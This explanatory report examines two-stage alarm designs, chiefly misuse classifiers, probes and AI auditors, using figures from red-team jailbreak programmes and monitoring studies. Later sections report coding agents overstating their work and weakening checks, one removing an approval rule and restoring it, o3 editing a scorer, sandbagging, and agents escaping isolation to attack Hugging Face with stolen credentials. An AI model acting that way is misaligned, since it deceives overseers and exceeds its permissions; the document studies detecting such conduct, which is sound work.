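A probe's error rates on long prompts depend on how many tokens it averages over. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with prompts that had a mean length of more than 900,000 tokens. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks, because the harmless text around an attack diluted its signal. A probe that relied on its highest-scoring single tokens missed none, but it raised alarms on 82% of the harmless prompts. A third probe,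 which used the highest average from any ten-token window, missed 3% of the attacks and raised alarms on 1.2% of the harmless prompts.

A probe that scores each token is hard to train because the labels apply only to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange often begins with harmless sentences, and ordinary training would push the probe to treat those sentences as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give the most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. The harmless opening of a harmful exchange then barely counts, but any confident alarm in a harmless exchange counts heavily, as it should, because a single alarm can stop the whole answer.

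### Four systems compared

Anthropic developed the final system in stages and paid people to search for jailbreaks in each. The first design has one classifier for prompts and another that evaluates answers without their prompts. The second, an exchange classifier, evaluates prompts and answers together. The third is a cascade of two text classifiers, in which a small one passes about 10% of traffic to one three times its size. The fourth is the system with the probe.

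The testers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them, each meeting at least half as many grading criteria as an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
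|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The final system refuses more traffic than the cascade before it (500 exchanges per million, up from 360), but it uses an eighth as much compute and has a lower rate of discovered vulnerabilities. The 87% drop in refusals in Anthropic's summary is relative to the original 2025 system, which refused 0.38% of traffic. Relative to the newer implementation of that design in the table, the drop is 32%.

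The improvement in robustness is less certain than the saving in computation, because the final system's rate is based on only one discovered vulnerability. At the earlier cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and almost half of such trials would yield one or none. Even at the oldest system's rate, the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. The payments and questions also changed between trials. Other evidence does favour the final system, since nobody found a universal jailbreak for it in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, whereas experts outside the paid programme found some for the cascade of text classifiers using automated tools.

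A further test used about 7,000 stored exchanges in which testers had tried to get forbidden information. The researchers set every classifier, and every pair of classifiers, to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. At this rate, the probe combined with the Haiku classifier let through the fewest attacks, fewer even than a pair of external classifiers that cost more. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the same data, which somewhat overstates the performance of all the pairs, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and Haiku.

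The combination probably works well because the probe and the external classifier make different mistakes. The rank correlation between their scores was lower than that between the scores of the two external classifiers. However, Cunningham and colleagues measured this on attempted attacks, while the number of false alarms that survive a cross-check depends on shared errors among harmless cases. The equal refusal rate is indirect evidence that those shared errors are limited, since the combination couldn't have done so well if it had needed a much stricter threshold to control false alarms. The two signals still have common causes of error, because they process the same exchange and, in these experiments, the probe learned from labels produced by another Constitutional Classifier. The probe also raised more alarms than the external classifiers on harmless scientific requests, which are among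 the hardest to tell from misuse.

### Why a refusal rate is not a false-alarm rate

In its summary, Anthropic calls the 0.05% a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all production traffic that the system refused, including correct refusals. When harmful requests are rare, the difference hardly affects the false-alarm rate, but the precision (the share of refusals that were correct) remains unknown.

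Suppose a system refuses 500 of every million exchanges and catches 90% of the harmful ones. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, 90 of the refusals are correct and 410 are false alarms, so the precision is 18% and the false-alarm rate is 0.041%. If only one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, nine refusals are correct, so the precision is 1.8% and the false-alarm rate is 0.049%. Precision can therefore differ tenfold at the same refusal rate. Someone would have to judge a sample of the refused exchanges to tell the two cases apart.

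### Which cases the second stage receives

Anthropic escalates the exchanges with the highest probe scores, whereas McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, escalate the conversations whose scores are closest to the median. Their probe uses activations from one layer of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to look for "high-stakes" conversations, such as requests for medical advice, in which a model's answer could lead to significant harm. A language model then scores the escalated conversations, and the researchers average its score with the probe's. The other conversations keep the probe's score.

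This cascade was more accurate than the probe alone across a wide range of computing budgets. It helped even when the second model was small and less accurate than the probe, which suggests that the two made different mistakes. But half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the median score fell near the boundary between high-stakes conversations and the rest. When danger is rare, the median conversation is clearly harmless. In the running example of a million cases, if scores follow the normal model, the 5% of cases nearest the median would include 50,000 harmless cases and almost certainly none of the 100 dangerous ones. An operator copying this design would have to send the cases nearest the alarm threshold to the second model instead.

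McKenzie and colleagues also found that neither stage was good enough alone. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. They suggest running the probe at a false-alarm rate of 20% to 40%, where it catches far more, and having the second stage check the conversations it flags. Real traffic is probably harder than their test, because GPT-4o labelled the conversations and the researchers discarded those it labelled ambiguous.

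Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a cascade to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe scores each request, and Gemini decides only the cases in which the score falls between two thresholds, as in the medical "believe the extreme" rule.

The probe and the language model have different strengths, as their error rates on the test sets show.

| Test set | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
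|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms on harmless security conversations | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Missed attacks in short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks that develop over a conversation | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks rewritten to avoid detection | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe raises fewer false alarms on the security questions that most resemble attacks, and the language model, Flash, misses fewer of the less obvious attacks. Together they had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. Consulting Flash on about 8% of requests gave a lower error than either could reach alone. But the margins of error were wide and mostly overlapped, so the ranking is tentative. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't do much against attackers who adapt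 to the filter. Google has since put such probes into its public Gemini service.

To choose a threshold, the team had to decide how bad each kind of error was. They minimised a weighted average of the false-alarm rate on ordinary requests (weight 50) and the miss rate (weight 5), so one percentage point of false alarms counted as much as ten percentage points of misses. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, this makes about 10,000 false alarms per million requests count as much as ten missed attacks. The weights then imply that a missed attack is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

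OpenAI's first stage checks the topic of content, not whether it is misuse. Cunningham and colleagues quote the company describing it as a fast classifier that determines whether content is related to biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three models in that family as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. According to the security company NeuralTrust, the filter for these models flags both cyber and biological content, and a second model trained to reason about safety then examines the flagged content.

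A topic is easier to recognise than an intention, and harder to hide, because a useful answer about a virus has to discuss the virus. Suppose 5% of a million exchanges concern biology, including all 100 dangerous ones. A perfect topic filter would raise the base rate of dangerous exchanges from one in 10,000 to one in 500 without missing any. But the second stage would then receive only exchanges that look somewhat dangerous, so a false-alarm rate measured on everyday conversation would no longer apply.

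SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes an outside test using biology prompts labelled benign, dual-use (useful for both research and weapons) or high-risk. Sol, the largest of the three models, answered 99% of the benign prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90%. At Sol's rates, the 50,000 biology exchanges would produce 66 correct refusals and about 500 false ones. The test measured the final response, which also depends on the model's own training to refuse, so it doesn't show how well the two-stage filter works alone.

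### A suicide-risk detector in daily use

The same design can detect people in danger instead of people seeking to do harm. In Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI, a separate detector checks users' messages for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Its first stage uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and its makers tuned it to miss as few cases as possible. A slower language model then checks each alarm to remove false ones. If the model confirms the alarm, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and ways to reach a person. The chatbot can also recommend a crisis line, regardless of the detector's result.

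In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, half from September 2025 and half from December. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI. The team ran another language model, the judge, four times on each conversation. For the September conversations, one positive result counted as a flag. This produced more cases than the clinicians could review, so the team required three positive results for the December conversations.

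| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Of these, caught by the detector | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Sent to clinicians | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Confirmed as real risk | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Of these, no crisis resources from the chatbot either | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The detector therefore missed at least 80 conversations with real risk. The chatbot provided crisis resources in 77 of them. The other three concerned self-harm without suicidal intent. In one missed conversation, a user set up a private code of shapes and colours to describe their state of mind. Later messages in the code contained nothing explicit for the detector to find, but the chatbot interpreted them correctly and gave crisis resources.

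The whole system thus combines a confirmation rule within the detector with an either-one rule between the detector and the chatbot.

Stamatis and colleagues put the failure rate at 0.38%, or three of the 800 flagged conversations, but many of the 800 contained no real risk. Among the 80 conversations with real risk that the detector is known to have missed, the chatbot also failed in three, or 3.75%. The detector's sensitivity is hard to determine because clinicians didn't review the 456 conversations that it caught. Even if all 456 were true alarms, it would have caught 85% of the real risks that the judge found.

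A random sample suggests a lower figure. Clinicians who couldn't see the judge's or the detector's verdicts reviewed 600 of the 20,000 conversations and found real risk in six, or 1%. If that share holds for all 20,000, about 200 contained real risk and the detector missed at least two-fifths of them. But with only six cases, the total could be anywhere from about 75 to 430, and the missed share could be a little under a fifth. The chatbot gave crisis resources in all six. This is also weak evidence of how it handles risky conversations, since a system that failed in a third of them would still have a 9% chance of getting all six right.

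The audit can't measure the detector's false-alarm rate either, but false alarms may not matter much because the chatbot can continue the conversation after the banner appears, for example when a user mentions a suicide attempt from years ago.

### Milder responses and acceptable false alarms

How many false alarms an operator can accept depends on what happens after an alarm. Acting on an alarm is worthwhile as long as

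false alarms per true alarm < harm prevented by a true alarm / cost of a false alarm

A milder response to an alarm makes false alarms less disruptive, but it may also prevent less harm. A pause is one of the mildest responses. NeuralTrust reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra have classifiers on their activations. These classifiers pause an answer while a separate check decides whether to block it or let it continue, so a false alarm causes the user a short wait.

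Anthropic chose a stronger response for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. If classifiers detect a request related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, or copying the model's abilities, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes correctly diverted requests, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. It also can't be compared directly with the earlier filter's 0.05%, because a session may contain many exchanges and the new classifiers cover more subjects.

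*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives figures for comparing refusals with diversions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5's score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. On Agents' Last Exam, which tests longer tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of those diverted to it. If the diverted tasks were about as hard as the others, diverting a task lost just under a quarter of the value that refusing it would have lost.

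This difference can change which alarms are worth acting on. In the running example, acting on alarms that the second signal contradicts adds about 1,030 false alarms for each extra danger caught. Suppose helping an attacker is 500 times as bad as wrongly refusing a harmless request. Refusing every request that triggers one of these contradicted alarms would then do more harm than good. But helping the attacker is about 2,200 times as bad as wrongly diverting a harmless request, so diverting these requests is worthwhile if it prevents at least half the harm. The operator could refuse when both signals indicate danger and divert when only the primary classifier does.

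Anthropic used this latitude most freely in biology. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August the company rewrote the classifier's constitution and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related diversions by about 85% in its tests. If the requests that now pass are harmless, as Anthropic intended, at least about 85% of the original biology alarms were false.

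Some of these false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but the classifier blocks anyway, so that someone who gets slightly past the filter reaches only material in the margin, not the dangerous material beyond it. The margin also makes it harder to say what counts as an error. In the system card for the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". By that definition, a harmless request inside the margin is not a false positive, although it is a false alarm in the sense used here.

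Telling users about a diversion also has a drawback. Fable 5 at first had a hidden safeguard against some requests about developing language models, which Anthropic soon replaced with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, the company said that people can probe visible safeguards for weaknesses, so these have to be more robust, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause very few false positives. It still called the hidden version the wrong choice, because users should know which safeguards apply to them.

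Diverting a request to a weaker model protects against misuse only if that model can't give the dangerous help itself, and the weaker models keep improving. By August, Fable 5's diverted biology questions went to Claude Opus 5. According to an Anthropic help page, that model now has stronger safeguards of its own, which send some risky requests to a still less capable model and block others outright. Anthropic is also starting to consider how much it trusts the user's account, a second signal from outside the conversation.

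## Language models and people as reviewers of alarms

The second stage of a misuse filter only scores the text it receives. A reviewer, whether a language model or a person, can also examine the evidence behind an alarm, gather more, and explain the verdict.

### Repeating a scanner's attacks

A web-vulnerability scanner attacks a website for its owner. It sends requests that contain hostile input and reports a finding if the response suggests that the attack worked. These attacks include SQL injection, in which the website's database runs part of the input as a command; command injection, in which the server does; and cross-site scripting, in which a visitor's browser runs the attacker's script. Many findings are false, and sorting them by hand is slow.

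Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades*, tested language models as reviewers of such findings. They prepared 200 cases on two deliberately insecure training websites, 87 with a real vulnerability and 113 without. A commercial scanner, Burp Suite Professional, found 70 of the 87 and raised false alarms on 21 of the 113. Six language models working without the scanner caught at least 95% of the vulnerabilities, but they also raised alarms on between 50% and 85% of the harmless cases. The researchers therefore kept the scanner as the first stage and had a model review its 91 findings, as follows:

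1. A program extracts the original request from the scanner's report.
2. It logs in to the website and obtains a fresh session cookie, plus a one-time token if the form needs one.
3. It sends the request again and records the first 4,096 characters of the response.
4. The language model reads the request and the response, and judges whether the finding is true.
5. The program removes the findings that the model judged false.

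Sending the request again gives the model new evidence. GLM-4, one of the models, removed ten of the 21 false findings when the researchers supplied fresh responses and seven when they supplied the scanner's stored ones.

### Single cases and grouped alerts

Scanners usually group findings before anyone reviews them. Burp grouped its 91 findings into about 30 alerts, one for each address on the website. All 21 false findings were in about five alerts that also contained true findings. A reviewer who gives one verdict per alert can't remove those false findings without also removing the true ones.

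Reviewing each case separately removes this constraint. The reviewer can still give every case in a group the same answer, as a group verdict would, but can also give different answers within the group. The best possible result from reviewing single cases is therefore at least as good as the best from reviewing groups. Sun and colleagues tested whether models achieve this in practice. The table shows the grouped reviews that removed the most false findings and two reviews of single cases by GLM-4.

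| Review | False findings removed (of 21) | True findings lost (of 70) | Precision afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 77% |
| Grouped alerts | 9 | 25 | 79% |
| Single cases, basic prompt | 10 | 22 | 81% |
| Single cases, detailed prompt | 10 | 16 | 83% |

The detailed prompt told the model where on the page to look for evidence of each kind of attack, which misleading text to ignore and how to treat a website's error messages. It kept a net six more true findings but removed no more false ones. With so few cases, the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.26). The advantage of reviewing cases one at a time is also less consistent than the table suggests. A milder grouped review by GLM-4 removed five false findings and lost nine true ones, while a single-case review without the advice on error messages also removed five false findings but lost eleven true ones.

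Even the best review lost 1.6 true findings for each false one it removed. Using it on these findings would be worthwhile only if a false finding did more harm than a missed vulnerability, which is hard to imagine. The review confirmed 77% of the true findings and 52% of the false ones, so its agreement has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, about the same as the pressure check's ratio for ventricular tachycardia. On a scanner with lower precision, the review would remove more false findings for each true one lost. With ten false findings for every true one, the same rates would remove about 21 false findings for each true one lost.

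All ten of the false findings the model removed were SQL injections, but it also rejected 13 of the 18 real SQL injections. A database error can mean that an injection worked, or only that harmless input contained a fragment of SQL, and the two responses look much alike. For command injection and file inclusion (an attack that makes a website open a file it shouldn't), the model kept every finding, true or false. It also kept all four false findings of cross-site scripting, because the text of a page doesn't show whether a script would run, and a browser would have to load the page to check.

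The researchers repeated the review with another scanner, OWASP ZAP, which groups its findings differently. Of its 27 false findings, 26 appeared in groups that also held true ones. Reviewing cases individually removed eight false findings, but also seven of the 55 true ones. All seven were command injections whose repeated requests produced no visible output. The model therefore had no evidence that the commands had run, and it labelled the findings false. Aboukhalil and colleagues' heart-rhythm program avoided this error for most alarms by keeping an alarm whenever the pressure wave was too poor to contradict it. A reviewer of scanner findings could likewise have a third verdict, "undecided", that leaves the finding in place.

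All these percentages are rough. The 95% confidence interval for the share of false findings removed is 19% to 76%, and Sun and colleagues estimate that detecting a ten-point improvement would take about 200 false findings. Both training websites are public, so the models may have been trained on them.

### Giving the reviewer the right measurements

A better model can't make up for irrelevant evidence. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) tested this with Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA model that drives a simulated car. At each step, Alpamayo writes a short statement of what it is about to do and why, and plans the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds. Another model, the judge, compares the two and raises an alarm if the path doesn't carry out the stated manoeuvre. The judge raises its own alarms instead of reviewing a classifier's, but like a reviewer, it must decide from limited evidence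 whether something is wrong.

In the simpler version, the judge received the car's planned positions and speeds, measured relative to its initial position and heading. These numbers are misleading on a bend. In one case, Alpamayo's output described a slight move left to avoid a rubbish bin, but the planned path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, so the judge raised an alarm. The alarm was false because the road curved right. Within its lane, the car did move left, from 0.96 metres right of centre to 0.54 metres left of it.

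The improved version added the car's distance from the centre of its lane, calculated from a detailed map. People had labelled 100 pairs of statements and paths, of which 74 matched and 26 didn't. Four judges produced these results:

| Judge | False alarms, motion only (of 74) | False alarms, with lane data | Mismatches caught, motion only (of 26) | Mismatches caught, with lane data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
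| Qwen3.5-4B | 28 | 16 | 22 | 23 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16 | 7 | 19 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15 | 4 | 18 | 21 |
| Jev 1.14 | 28 | 22 | 21 | 23 |

With lane data, every judge raised fewer false alarms and caught more mismatches, whereas a higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more mismatches. For Opus 5.5, the likelihood ratio of an alarm rose from 3.4 to 15. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that can run on a single graphics processor, reached 4.1 with lane data, slightly better than Opus without it. Part of the gain may come from the instructions, because Yu and colleagues also adapted the scoring guide and the worked examples to the new data.

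Most of the remaining errors involve things the judge still couldn't measure. When Alpamayo's stated plan was to keep its distance from the car in front, the judge received no data on that car. Qwen inferred from a mild acceleration that the gap was closing and raised a false alarm. Judges also interpreted some statements too literally. For example, Qwen rejected a "stop" because the car was creeping forward at a few centimetres per second.

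Consecutive alarms can serve as a crude second check, because the car makes a new plan every tenth of a second. Requiring Qwen to flag two plans in a row raised its precision from 58% to 88% but lowered its sensitivity from 88% to 60%. The models were also too slow to keep up with the car. Qwen took about 30 seconds to produce a verdict, and DeepSeek took almost four. Only Jev, which outputs probabilities instead of text, came close to the car's speed.

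A statement and a path from the same model can also be wrong together. Of Alpamayo's 150 statements, 50 were unreliable, usually because they described something that the camera images didn't support, such as a car ahead that was in the next lane. People picked out the reliable statements by hand, and the judges saw only pairs with those statements. In two of the nine pairs with unsafe paths, the path exactly matched the statement, so comparing them could not have revealed the danger.

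### Arguing against the alarm

A reviewer asked whether an alarm is correct may look for reasons to agree. One remedy is to instruct the reviewer to argue that the alarm is wrong before deciding. Researchers did this in August 2026 when they searched 8,600 real sessions of coding agents (language models that write and run software) for two kinds of misconduct: overstating how complete or well tested their work was, and weakening a check on their work without permission. In one severe case, an agent removed the rule that another person must approve changes to a shared codebase, added its own change and then restored the rule.

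Claude Opus 5 judged each session against a long written rubric. To refine the rubric, the researchers ran it on 100 random sessions and checked the severe flags by hand. They then gave severe flags to another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had to write the strongest case that the misconduct hadn't happened and then decide whether to overturn the flag. The researchers examined the disagreements and revised the rubric.

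When a disagreement exposes an unclear rule in the rubric, correcting that rule prevents the same false alarm in every later session, whereas a confirmation rule cancels false alarms one at a time and leaves the primary classifier unchanged. But the sceptic saw only sessions that the judge had flagged, so it couldn't reveal misconduct that the rubric missed. The method also assumes that the sceptic doesn't share the judge's mistakes, but even models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

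Using the final rubric, the judge flagged severe weakening of checks in 1.9% of sessions from a public collection and severe overstatement in 1.8%. At such low rates, wrongly flagging 1% of the sessions without a severe problem would make about half of the severe flags false. The researchers therefore told the judge to call a case severe only on strong evidence in the transcript and to treat anything unknown as not severe. This should reduce false alarms but makes misses more likely. The researchers found omissions particularly hard to catch, because showing that an agent never ran a required review means checking the whole session. One user's sessions accounted for almost half of the severe cases of weakened checks, perhaps because that user had written unusually explicit rules that the agents could break.

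### Auditors that read every log

An AI auditor that reads every record is a primary classifier, however carefully it reasons, so the base-rate problem applies to it in full. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested several models in this role, using logs that METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had published with labels from human reviewers. Some logs contain reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on a task to get a high score. In one, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to solve a programming problem but edited the scoring function to accept any answer. Other logs contain sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately performs below its ability.

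At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. The sandbagging figure may not hold for real cases, because most examples came from models that researchers had instructed to sabotage the task. The researchers then edited those instructions out of the models' reasoning.

OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news item that appears to describe the same study, reports that GPT-5 caught 98% of reward hacking. It also reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. An auditor that caught 98% of misconduct and flagged 5% of clean logs would have that precision if about 3.3% of logs contained misconduct.

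Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested aren't suitable where nearly every case must be caught, but are very useful for estimating how common misconduct is. An estimate can correct for false alarms without identifying them:

share of logs with misconduct = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

If the auditor above flags 8% of logs, the estimate is 0.03 / 0.93, or 3.2%. The correction depends on knowing the false-alarm rate accurately. If the true rate were 4.5% instead of 5%, the estimate would be 3.7%. If misconduct occurred in only one log in 10,000, an error of that size would be much larger than the rate being estimated.

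The same auditor would do much better as a second stage. Suppose it reads only logs that another auditor has flagged, and 40% of those contain misconduct. If the two auditors' errors were independent, 93% of the alarms that both raised would be true. However, two language models reading the same log are unlikely to make independent errors. Hall and Thompson have also begun to study whether a model judges other models from its own company too leniently.

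### Taking the agent's side

A reviewer that reads an agent's reasoning also reads the agent's excuses for its actions. METR encountered this problem while investigating an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing whether agents could exploit flaws in software. The agents were meant to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face to learn how OpenAI's test was scored. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. The three investigators couldn't read all of this, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol.

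METR found that the reviewing model often "uncritically adopt[ed] the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. For example, one attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, with a description that made the change look innocent. The reviewing agent's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When METR asked a second reviewing agent to check the account, the second agent replied that it might have been too harsh, because the attacker had approval from the message board, meaning from the other attacking agents.

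The second review repeated the first one's error and added to it. Both reviews came from GPT-5.6 Sol, and both reviewers had read an explanation written from the attacker's point of view. The same model also powered about 5% of the attacking agents. METR found no specific sign that the reviewers had deliberately played down the behaviour, but couldn't rule it out.

For a reviewer, this bias is worse than random error because it cancels true alarms in exactly the cases where the agent has a plausible story. The rubric for the coding sessions is meant to prevent this by disregarding an agent's own claim that a check didn't apply to its work. Only the user's instructions, the system's instructions or files that existed beforehand can establish that. Zanolini's payment monitors made far fewer errors once they could no longer read the paying agent's note. But withholding an agent's explanation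 can also hide the clearest evidence of misconduct, which is sometimes in its reasoning, as when o3 described how it would fool the scorer.

The reviewing agents also made plain mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of records. METR believes that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but people could not have done the investigation in the time available. The agents' work was hard to check because they produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and short excerpts made little sense without the surrounding messages.

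### People as the second signal

People aren't necessarily better than language models at this work. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), two audits by a language model at least partly identified 17 of 33 acts of sabotage, the same number as three to six human audits combined. People also disagree on hard cases. Two of Yu and colleagues' annotators agreed on the reliability of nine out of ten ordinary driving statements, but on only 13 of 19 from a set chosen for its hazardous scenes.

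People who review a machine's alarms are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's verdict without checking it properly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated breast X-rays after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Of the 40 suggestions in the main part of the experiment, 12 were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

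Automation bias means that the classifier and the reviewer are no longer conditionally independent signals. A radiologist who would rarely make a certain mistake alone makes it often after a machine has made it first. Testing reviewers without the machine's verdict will therefore overestimate how many false alarms they would cancel. Reviewers would be more independent if they recorded a judgement before seeing the score, but in a cascade this works only partly, because they know that every case has already raised an alarm.

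The other habit is missing things that seldom appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools among other objects in images resembling X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found a similar difference among radiologists, who missed about 30% of cancers when cancers were as rare as in ordinary screening and 12% when half of the cases were cancers.

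Automation bias makes a reviewer more likely to accept each alarm, while a long run of false alarms makes them more likely to dismiss the next one. If a language model has already examined the alarm and called it harmless, both effects make the reviewer more likely to dismiss it. This arrangement is the most dangerous for a rare true alarm, because the reviewer adds little protection against the model's mistakes.

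People miss more true alarms when true alarms are rare, which is also a reason to filter alarms before a person sees them. In the running example, just under 1% of the primary classifier's 10,094 alarms are true. If people reviewed them all and missed 30% of the true ones, as the volunteers did at that rate, they would catch about 66 of the 95. An automatic second signal would cancel 9.5 true alarms but cut the list to about 286, of which 30% are true. At that higher rate, people might miss between 7% and 16% of the remaining true alarms, and so catch between 72 and 80. The filter could therefore increase the number of dangers caught. This is a rough extrapolation from a laboratory task, and it ignores automation bias.

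### A cancelled alarm that still brought the police

A correct review helps only if the people who act on alarms hear about it. On 20 October 2025, a gun-detection system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, raised an alert about a 16-year-old student who had been holding a crisp packet. The system, made by Omnilert, uses a learned model to look for weapons in camera footage, and people then check its alerts.

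The school district's security staff looked at the alert, found no weapon and cancelled it within minutes. According to the school's account, the principal didn't immediately realise that they had cancelled it and reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called for support. Armed officers came, handcuffed the student, searched him and found no weapon.

The confirmation rule produced the right result here, but someone who could act on the original alert had already received it, and she acted despite the cancellation. The district's superintendent said afterwards that the program had done what it was supposed to do, by raising an alert for people to check. That is true of the detection and the review, but not of the response. A count of the reviewers' verdicts would include this case as a suppressed false alarm, even though the student still faced the response to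 it.

An operator can prevent this by holding each alert until a reviewer has confirmed it, but if there is a gun, people could die during the delay. The operator can instead alert everyone at once, send any cancellation to the same people, and require whoever calls the police to check the alert's current status first. Officers already on their way need the cancellation too, because they will approach a student very differently if they know that reviewers saw no gun in the image.

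## Second signals that are missing, late or under attack

The security staff in Baltimore County cancelled the gun alert because they had looked at the image and seen no weapon. If nobody had been on duty, the alert would also have gone unconfirmed, but that would have been no evidence that the student was unarmed. A second signal can fail to confirm an alarm for four reasons:

- There is no danger.
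- The channel is broken, disconnected or was never installed.
- The danger is of a kind that the signal can't detect.
- The signal hasn't had enough time to respond.

Silence from the second signal is a reason to suppress the alarm only if the signal is working. In the running example, a working signal's silence is about a tenth as likely in a dangerous case as in a harmless one (0.10 / 0.98), so it is good evidence of safety. If the channel is dead, silence is equally likely in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds of danger stay at 1 to 105, the same as after the primary classifier's alarm.

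Dangers that a signal can't detect are harder to deal with than broken hardware. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) reviews ways to catch the errors of learned models that interpret camera images and other sensor data. A backup sensor can take over from a faulty camera, but it doesn't help a pedestrian detector that was trained in summer recognise people in winter coats. A model with no category for dogs can't correctly classify a dog crossing the road, however good the image. Ferreira and colleagues therefore advise that the response to an unknown object shouldn't depend on a better classification. The model's own confidence is a poor guide, because neural networks can be wrong with high confidence. An operator can at least limit suppression to the kinds of alarm that the second signal can refute, as Aboukhalil and colleagues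 suggested when they proposed leaving ventricular tachycardia out of their pressure check.

### Three policies for a missing signal

When the second signal is missing, the system can suppress the alarm, let it stand or pass it to a person. Suppose the signal is missing for 5% of the primary classifier's true alarms and 5% of its false ones, which amounts to 4.75 true alarms and 500 false ones. Suppose also that a person reviewing them recognises 70% of the true alarms, as volunteers did in the luggage experiment when targets were this rare, and cancels 98% of the false ones.

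| Policy when the second signal is missing | True alarms kept | False alarms kept | Precision | Alarms for people to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress the alarm | 81.2 | 190 | 30% | 0 |
| Let the alarm stand | 86.0 | 690 | 11% | 0 |
| Pass it to a person | 84.6 | 200 | 30% | 505 |

Suppressing the alarms looks best if only false alarms are counted, because precision doesn't measure missed dangers. Letting the alarms stand adds about 105 false alarms for each extra danger caught. Passing them to a person avoids most of the false alarms and most of the missed dangers, but it takes about 150 reviews for each extra danger caught and works only if someone is available in time.

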